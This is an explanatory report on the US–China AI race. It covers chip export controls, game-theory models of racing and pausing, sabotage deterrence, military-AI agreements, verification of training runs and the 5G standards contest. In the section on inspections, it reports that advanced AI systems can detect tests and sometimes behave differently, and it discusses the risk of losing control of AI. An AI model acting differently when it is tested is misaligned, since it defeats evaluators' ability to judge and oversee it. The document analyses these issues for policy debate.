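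Even a gap that wide can close quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on our new* (2026) reports that, in tests on three simulated computer networks, the model Moonshot released in October 2026 performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. In July, the British institute had estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trailed the frontier in cyberattacks by four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. But Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by the time Moonshot matched it, and o1 was likewise out of date soon after DeepSeek released R1.

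### Do chip controls protect the lead?

The American government has tried to preserve its lead mainly by limiting China's access to chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, with refusal as the default. It tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives as a reason that China was seeking critical technologies to modernize its armed forces. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

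In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls on China as well, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities AI Semiconductors* explains that from January 15, 2026, officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. The Federal Register (2026) text caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. Exporters must also certify that these sales will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

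Officials have since approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing's discouragement may have kept actual sales well below that number.

The controls still had a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. The Commerce Department addressed this in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The department said that such compute could be used to train models that support cyber-espionage or weapons development. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

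Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100, which came before the H200, has nearly 16,000 units, so the rule applies to data centers with more than about 760 of them. That is less than 1 percent of the 100,000 chips in the largest training runs that CSIS described. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The department also began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

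John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026)). But *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* points out that the rule covers shipments of hardware, not the rental itself. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly, but the Senate has not passed it.

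Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to get around the controls, which is good evidence that the controls hurt, since companies with all the chips they wanted would not bother. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports from trade data that about $3 billion worth of chips went through Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips abroad provide a quarter of China's compute. But the same figures show that the controls leaked badly.

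Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the controls have backfired. Over three years of tightening, the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed, and Chinese laboratories learned to do more with less. Chinese chipmakers improved too. In 2022 the manufacturer SMIC surprised experts by producing an advanced type of chip on older machines, printing each complex pattern in several simpler steps. According to CSIS, Huawei is trying to remove American components from its entire chip supply chain, and reportedly has a prototype EUV machine that it hopes to use for volume production in 2027.

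The timing alone does not prove that the controls caused this progress. Chinese laboratories might have caught up faster with unlimited chips, and China wanted its own chip industry anyway, since the State Council had already listed high-end chips as a weakness in 2017. Supporters of the controls also cannot credit them with the seven-month lag, because Epoch's comparison begins in 2023 and has no data from before the first controls.

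Export controls can plausibly both slow Chinese models in the near term and give Chinese firms a reason to build a chip industry that will be harder to restrict later. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on whether and when AI starts to improve itself. Someone who expects this to begin within a few years, and to accelerate, could reasonably accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s to gain a few months now. If the race has no finish line, those months are worth far less, and the United States will face a competitor that no longer needs its chips.

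## Are governments trapped into racing, or can they agree on limits?

People who think an AI race is unavoidable usually argue that if the United States slows down and China does not, China wins, but if neither slows down, the United States at least has a chance. They conclude that the United States should keep racing regardless of what China does, and Chinese officials can reason the same way. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call this a prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning is valid only if governments value the possible outcomes in a particular way.

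### One number apart

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to hold back on advanced AI or race. In each cell below, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. Promising to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

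If the value of winning alone drops from 4 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters must work together to catch a stag, but any of them can catch a hare alone.

Stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B. If both hold back or both race, neither has a reason to change. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should race even if it is certain that B will hold back.

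Winning might be worth only 2 because the winner may not be able to control what it has built. Suppose A thinks that a system built in haste has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If A considers a disaster no worse than losing, which is worth 0, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. That is more than the 3 A gets if both sides hold back, so A remains in a prisoner's dilemma. If A values a disaster at −6, racing alone is worth 3.2 − 1.2 = 2, and the game is a stag hunt. Two officials could therefore agree on the odds of a disaster and still disagree about whether to race, because only one of them considers losing to China nearly as bad as a disaster.

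Fear of a disaster should also make a race worth less to each country when both take part. If its value fell below 0, each country would do better to hold back, whatever the other did.

### Why close rivals cut corners

A government or company can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

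A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up can catch up only by dropping its safety to 0, which would make a disaster certain, so it gains nothing by trying. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it and keep some chance of success. The leader therefore settles at 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

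If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), again capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Safety falls as more teams join because a team with little chance of winning rarely faces the risk in its own design. The table applies the formulas with μ set to 2, so the range of capability counts for twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
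|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals and more knowledge usually raise the risk, but not always. If teams know only their own capability, a highly capable team can be careful, and a larger field is more likely to include such a team. With μ at 8 and enmity at 1, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 1.6 percent with five. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

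An inspector who confirmed that a rival had stopped training large models would give countries in a stag hunt the confidence they lack. The result about knowledge concerns how capable the teams are, not whether they are keeping a promise, so it is not in itself an argument against inspections. But the inspector might also learn how far the rival had got, and the result does apply to that.

The model gives some support to racing, since a leader can be more careful when it is further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China not to attack while it falls behind, and an American government that wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. The lead would also have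 to be large, but Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months.

### When a pause serves self-interest

Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that a disaster could be no worse than the worst kind of defeat. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked when a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be in a state's own interest.

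Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe if it wins, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins but improves its chance of winning. Four other quantities matter:

- the gap in capability between the two states
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
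- the cost *C* of losing control of the AI, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty σ, which makes the result of the race less predictable

If two equally capable states both pause, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, but only 85 percent of those wins are safe. Racing is therefore worth about 0.70, minus 12 percent of *C*. If *C* is below about 1.6, a state would race even if its rival paused. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, it would pause if it trusted its rival to pause too. Above that, it would pause whatever its rival did.

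The same formulas, applied to equal states under other assumptions, give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. They call the region where states race Preemption and the region where states pause Safe Harmony. A pause becomes easier if winning matters less or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

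A large gap produces a fourth world, Subversion. If σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner would win an even contest 95 percent of the time, it can pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard will race to catch up unless *C* is above about 3.9. A responsible leader's caution can therefore give a desperate rival a reason to race.

The model shows that racing need not always be in a state's interest, but it does not show that a moratorium is in anyone's interest now. Nobody has measured *C*. Roussel and his colleagues based the 15 percent figure on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes from advanced AI, but they were not asked how much of that danger a pause would remove. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. The assumption that a pause makes AI completely safe is also optimistic, since researchers might still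 not know how to control AI when the pause ends.

Another assumption is that both states agree on *C*. Suppose they are equally capable and winning is everything, but one puts *C* at 3 and the other at 1. The less worried state determines what both do, because it will race and the other will then race too, since its *C* of 3 is well below 8.9.

Roussel and his colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried. They cite a 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, the declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the safety institutes that followed. They also cite Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Donald Trump rescinded it when he returned to office. Public concern may have grown, but American policy has not moved steadily in one direction.

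Rendall and his colleagues reach a similar conclusion without equations. They argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI. The chance that China wins is a weak argument against racing, since a country that stays out can also be overtaken. The argument is stronger if China is not yet racing in earnest and American behavior would provoke it to do so.

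War could come from uncertainty about who is ahead. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so each side might think it would win, or fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so the two sides could fight there. Rendall and his colleagues admit that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, but leaders would also be careless about losing control of AI.

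The risk of losing control of AI could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because losing control would hurt the winner of a race as well as the loser. Racing makes this outcome more likely by leaving less time for safety research and encouraging secrecy.

### Does talk of a race start one?

If governments are in a stag hunt, what they expect of each other and what they say both matter. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict, and looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration.

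Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives many examples of people using the race as an argument against rules. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them on similar grounds. In China, regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI in 2023, dropping a general requirement for licenses but keeping security assessments and controls on content. Abiri sees the same competitive logic here, but he acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements. A wish to help Chinese companies grow would explain the change equally well.

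These examples show that people use race talk to defend policies they want, but not that the talk causes a race. To show causation, researchers would need to find that officials' decisions changed after the talk changed, while the rival's capabilities stayed the same. Internal records might show officials citing a rival's speeches as a reason to spend more. Researchers could also describe the same Chinese model to two groups of officials, tell only one group that it is a rival's move in a race, and see which group was more willing to cut safety tests.

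It is hard to tell whether competition with China caused a policy or was used to justify it later. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said afterward that R1 showed the decision was right. R1 can hardly have caused a decision Trump made the same day, so in this case it served as a justification after the fact.

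Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is how talk of a race would become a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the evidence is one person's remark.

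Critics of race talk say it is likely to create a race, but many of them also say that China, after nine years of hearing it, is still not racing to AGI. According to Transformer, China's "AI Plus" program does not mention AGI, and in its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" toward it. The critics could be right on both points if race talk takes effect slowly. But so far there is much better evidence that it weakens regulation in the United States than that it makes China race.

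Defenders of racing reply that a government has to respond to what its rival can do, whether or not the competition is called an arms race. The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* observes that they often also claim China would race regardless of what the United States did. In Richardson's equations, this means China's reaction to American arms is close to zero. Nobody has measured that reaction, but if the claim is right, American restraint would achieve nothing and American racing would not provoke China.

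Ignoring a rival's capabilities would be foolish, but those capabilities seldom force a government into one particular response. Anthropic and Nvidia are responding to the same Chinese progress, yet Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and Nvidia wants looser ones. Talk of a race matters most when, as here, the facts are compatible with several policies.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

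A government that does not fear unsafe AI might still hold back if racing would provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to gain sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors think that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that this kind of deterrence already exists among the major powers.

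In the first table above, such a threat would lower the payoff of 4 that a country gets from racing alone. If it lowered that payoff by more than 1, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, even for a country with complete confidence in its own engineers. Hendrycks and his coauthors worry that without something like this threat, officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

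A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if the state making it knows what the rival is building, can cause more than a short delay, and is willing to accept retaliation. Both sides must also know what would trigger an attack, and here the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power threatens to respond to a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, but a state that wants to stop a dangerous AI has to act before the AI exists, based on a guess about what a training run will produce.

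Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are skeptical of the proposal in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is more sympathetic, but he thinks the proposal needs changes before it can meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

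They add that leaders might become willing to risk a nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The threat may therefore fail to stop a project early on but lead to war later. It would also give each country a reason to hide its data centers and spread them out, which would make compliance with any later agreement harder to verify.

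### What governments have agreed

If the great powers were in a simple prisoner's dilemma, they would not give up anything useful without a way to punish cheating. If they were in a stag hunt, they might agree to real limits once they trusted each other enough. The agreements so far are a fairly weak test of which game they are in, because few require a government to give up something it wants.

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement is the clearest US–China commitment on military AI, but it is not a treaty and has no provision for inspection. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so keeping the promise probably requires them to give up little.

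In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to more contact between their governments. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists an AI dialogue, with an exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel and faster work on military communication, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

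Even the written accounts use different terms. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term for the technology. Xinhua's English list uses "AI".

A channel for incidents could help a government persuade its rival that an AI accident was not an attack. But a government can use the channel without slowing its own AI program. Trust was also low before the summit. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

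The most ambitious claim is about the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that November, and it rests on an official's spoken account. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

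A rule that humans must be involved in any military decision is broader than one that covers only launching major operations. A ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles without approval would violate the first but not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only watches a screen. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

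Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke quotes China's account of the meeting in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), which says the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version and not specifically about weapons. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

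| Date | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Announced in writing by both governments |
| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communication | A written promise to conclude one |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions made by AI | Bessent's spoken account |
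| November 2026 | Start drafting rules on autonomous weapons | Decision of a UN conference |

In Geneva on November 21, governments agreed to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

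The signatories of the 2015 open letter wanted a ban in place before a race began. Eleven years later, governments have agreed only to start drafting a text, which is progress but does not limit any weapons. When many countries negotiate, the least worried one can hold back the rest, much as the less worried state does in the two-player model.

These events rule out the strongest form of the trap, in which rivals cannot agree on anything, but they do not show that either the United States or China will give up a military advantage. Better evidence would be a written commitment that required a sacrifice from both governments and that both kept, such as a limit on the size of training runs or on weapons that can attack without approval.

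### What inspectors could count

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could limit missiles partly because they could count each other's silos by satellite. Missiles take up space, and a country can't build a thousand of them overnight. AI models are harder to count because they are files, which anyone who has them can copy to another building in hours. The chips that train a model for drug discovery can also train one for cyberattacks.

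Weapons raise the same problem. Two drones may look identical even though only one waits for a soldier's approval before attacking. Even if an inspector read a drone's software and found that it requires approval, the owner could install a different version the next day.

Examining a model directly is not much easier. Its parameters don't reveal what it can do, so an inspector would have to test it. Rendall and his colleagues point out that the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. Governments would also hesitate to let a rival's inspectors near a model because the inspectors might steal it.

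Hardware is a better target because few factories can make the most advanced chips, and large data centers need a lot of electricity and cooling. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 100,000 chips in one of the large training runs that CSIS described would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites could find such a site, and inspectors could count its chips and compare its power use with the work its owner had declared. The roughly 760 chips at the threshold of the new American export rule would draw about one megawatt and be much easier to hide.

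A treaty could therefore limit very large training runs more easily than it could limit what a model does or how a drone chooses its targets. But even limiting training runs would become harder over time. Rendall and his colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and counting large data centers would then no longer detect it.

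Imperfect inspections can still help. In the stag hunt above, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Suppose inspectors would notice the cheating early enough for the country to rejoin the race and get 0.5 instead. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 33 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. Without inspections, the threshold is 50 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections would make no difference unless an agreement also punished cheating.

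Some safety measures need no inspectors, because each country has its own reason to adopt them. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries benefited if the Soviets used them, because neither had reason to want Soviet officers to be able to launch weapons without orders. Rendall and his colleagues want countries to share methods for controlling AI in the same way. Developers would have a reason to use a method that worked, but if it slowed them down, they would be at a disadvantage against rivals that skipped it.

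## What was the contest over 5G, and who won it?

Companies and governments competed over the 5G technical standard, the patents on it and the sale of network equipment, and different competitors came out ahead in each. People who call AI the next 5G assume that their audience knows how this contest turned out.

### How a mobile network is built

When someone opens a web page on a phone, the phone exchanges radio signals with antennas on a nearby mast or roof. The antennas and the radios and computers that run them form the radio access network. It passes traffic to the core network, which checks that the customer has an account, tracks where the phone is and connects it to the internet.

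An operator needs only a few core sites but thousands of radio sites. Engineers have to visit each radio site to install and tune the equipment, so operators usually buy for a whole region or country at once and keep the equipment for years. Drei, one of Austria's three main operators, has several thousand sites. Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026) reports that Drei estimated a large-scale replacement would take years and cost several hundred million euros.

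Radio equipment is also hard to mix. In CSIS's *Can Telephones Race?* (about 2020), James Lewis explained that one company typically supplies the main components and the software as a single proprietary system. Early 5G also tied operators to their existing suppliers, because most operators began with "non-standalone" 5G, in which new 5G radios rely on the existing 4G network. An operator with Huawei's 4G equipment therefore had a reason to buy Huawei's 5G radios too. Even in November 2026, only about 100 of 390 commercial 5G operators had launched the standalone version, according to Ericsson figures in *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*, a post on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc.

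### One standard for the whole world

Earlier generations of mobile networks had competing standards. American operators used CDMA, which Qualcomm had developed, while Europe required GSM and China promoted its own 3G standard. For 5G, the industry agreed on one main set of specifications. Engineers wrote them in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which brings together seven standards organizations from Europe, North America and Asia.

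ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), a study from a Washington think tank, describes how 3GPP works. The organization has about 700 members, most of them companies. A member that wants to add something to the standard writes a proposal, called a contribution, which needs the support of four members to be introduced. A working group then debates and revises the proposal until there is general agreement. Formal votes on technical questions are rare.

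All suppliers, including Ericsson and Huawei, build to the same 3GPP specification, so a country that bans Huawei's equipment still uses techniques that Huawei's engineers proposed. Success in 3GPP can therefore bring a company prestige and patent income, but it does not force anyone to buy its equipment.

A 2016 dispute over error-correcting codes shows how the process works. Radio signals pick up noise, so a transmitter adds extra bits that let the receiver find and fix errors. The simplest method is to send every bit three times. If a 1 arrives as 1, 0, 1, the receiver goes with the majority and reads it as 1. This triples the amount of data, but engineers have found codes that need far fewer extra bits.

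Qualcomm favored low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which were about 50 years old. They arrange the bits in many small overlapping groups, each with an even number of 1s. The receiver changes doubtful bits until every group has an even number of 1s again. Huawei favored polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan had introduced in 2008. They combine the bits so that some positions become very reliable and others nearly useless, then put the data in the reliable ones.

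The working group planned to choose a code for data at a meeting in Lisbon that October and to record the technical observations behind its choice, according to *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) by AccelerComm, a British company that designs decoders. In Lisbon, companies including Ericsson, Orange, LG and Sony warned of "significant risk" in polar codes, which had no commercial implementations, in AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). They also raised concerns about LDPC codes. AccelerComm's *On the hardware implementation of channel decoders for short block lengths* (2016) later compared both types of code with an improved version of 4G's turbo codes.

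The companies divided only partly by country. Most supporters of polar codes were Chinese, but Deutsche Telekom and the Canadian operator Telus also supported them. Another group proposed LDPC codes for long blocks of data and polar codes for short ones.

The working group met again in Reno, Nevada, in November and reached "an agreement of sorts", according to *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016) by Signals Research, whose analysts attended. In the final standard, as 3GPP (2017) summarized it, LDPC codes protect the data and polar codes protect the control channel, which carries short instructions such as when a phone may transmit. This split made technical sense because LDPC codes handle large volumes of data well and polar codes work well on short messages. It also gave both camps something, and an outsider cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

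DW, the German broadcaster, described the dispute as a battle between Huawei and Qualcomm, but also cited an expert who thought the codes were merely alternative ways of doing the same thing. The commercial difference was greater. ABI Research's *5G NR coding schemes a new start with a long history* points out that the basic LDPC patents had expired, while patents on polar codes were still in force. A place in the standard was therefore especially valuable to companies that held polar patents.

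### Did Chinese companies manipulate the process?

The coding dispute later became a test of loyalty in China. According to CSIS, Lenovo's chairman had to apologize publicly in 2018 for his company's vote for an American proposal and promise never again to vote for a non-Chinese standard. The American proposal was almost certainly the one for LDPC codes. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese participants in two telecom standards meetings had been under orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. Such orders would break the rules of standards bodies.

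Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, tried to find out how common undue Chinese influence on technical standards was. They read submissions from 15 American private-sector organizations to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that had asked about Chinese influence. Only one organization described a case of undue influence, and two more said that the concern existed. American standards professionals also told Sheehan and Feldgoise privately that such cases were exceptions.

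This is useful evidence against the idea that China has taken over standards bodies, but the sample is small and the submissions date from 2021 or earlier. Sheehan and Feldgoise add that organizations may have kept quiet because they feared retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. Most of the 15 were industry associations, which can speak for many companies but may leave out something that only one member saw.

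Pressure on Chinese participants, even if real, may seldom change a standard. Bloc voting has limited value in 3GPP because members rarely vote on technical questions, although a large group can still hold up a consensus. Standards are also usually voluntary, so companies can ignore bad ones. Sheehan and Feldgoise found more serious problems at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency where governments have more say. Chinese companies have submitted many weak proposals there, often to collect a government subsidy for each one, and some American companies have stopped taking part.

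Huawei gained influence in 3GPP partly by submitting a large number of contributions. ITIF cites 2019 data showing that Huawei had submitted 19,473 contributions on 5G, of which 30 percent (about 5,800) were approved, while Ericsson had submitted 15,072, of which 34 percent (about 5,100) were approved. However, some counts include any edit as a contribution, so these totals are a better measure of effort than of importance.

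### Who earns money from the patents

A company whose patented invention becomes part of the standard can charge everyone who implements the standard, because they must license the patent. Owners of these standard-essential patents are expected to license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, and courts often have to decide what that means.

Phone makers usually pay 5G patent holders a fee for each handset. ITIF gives maximum rates of $2.50 for Huawei in 2021, and $5 for Ericsson and $16.25 for Qualcomm in 2017. LexisNexis (2026) estimates that 5G patent licensing is worth $15 billion a year.

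IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* compares the licensing income of four large patent owners. The shares below are each company's part of the combined total, which includes income from older technologies as well as 5G.

| Company | Patent licensing revenue, 2024 | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | $5.6 billion | 55% |
| Nokia | $2.3 billion | 23% |
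| Ericsson | $1.6 billion | 16% |
| Huawei | $0.6 billion | 6% |

Huawei has paid other companies nearly three times as much in royalties as it has collected, but it owns more patent families declared to 5G than anyone else, according to MLex (2026). (A family is a set of patents on the same invention in different countries.) Chinese companies hold 14 of the top 50 places in LexisNexis's ranking of 5G patent owners, while American and Japanese companies hold nine each.

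Counts like these are misleading because companies decide for themselves which patents to declare, and many declared patents are not essential. Suppose one company declares 1,000 patent families, of which 10 percent are essential, and another declares 400, of which 40 percent are essential. The second company has 160 essential families and the first has only 100. Patently (2025) counted more than 87,000 families declared to 5G by December 2024, too many for anyone to check thoroughly.

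The ranking of companies and countries by 5G patents can change with how the patents are assessed. *Who is leading 5G development*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, used estimates from an English court case of how many of each company's patents were essential to a technical standard. On 2020 data, it put companies from the European Union ahead of China's. LexisNexis ranks Huawei second to Qualcomm when it weights patents by value. The US patent office concluded in 2022 that no company or country was clearly winning.

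Banning a company's equipment does not end its patent income. An American who has never used a Huawei product may own a phone whose manufacturer pays Huawei royalties.

### Prices, warnings and bans

Huawei won many equipment orders by charging less. European telecom sources told CSIS that in one northern European country, Huawei bid perhaps 30 percent less than the existing Nordic supplier. ITIF repeats an allegation that Huawei once underbid competitors by 60 percent, at a price that would not have covered the cost of parts. A US House committee cited analysts who suspected that the Chinese government and military gave Huawei financial support. The Chinese government also helped by financing network projects abroad, often with conditions attached.

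Cheap money only partly explains Huawei's success. TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector* reports that network executives rate Huawei's technology highly, though many won't say so publicly. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei*, Huawei was early to develop equipment with large arrays of antennas, which strengthen the signal, and beat Ericsson and Nokia to market with a more efficient type of amplifier.

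American officials argued that the Chinese government might use hidden access to Huawei's equipment to spy, and that Chinese law would make it hard for Huawei to refuse. As Balbontin's chronology shows, the restrictions began with military purchases and spread to the whole American network.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | Ban on Pentagon purchases from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, for certain missions |
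| August 2018 | Ban on all federal purchases from both companies |
| May 2019 | Executive order allowing bans on dealings with "foreign adversaries" |
| March 2020 | Law banning risky telecom equipment and creating a program to remove it |
| January 2021 | Order for rural operators to replace Huawei equipment, with reimbursement |
| November 2022 | End of approvals for new Huawei telecom equipment |

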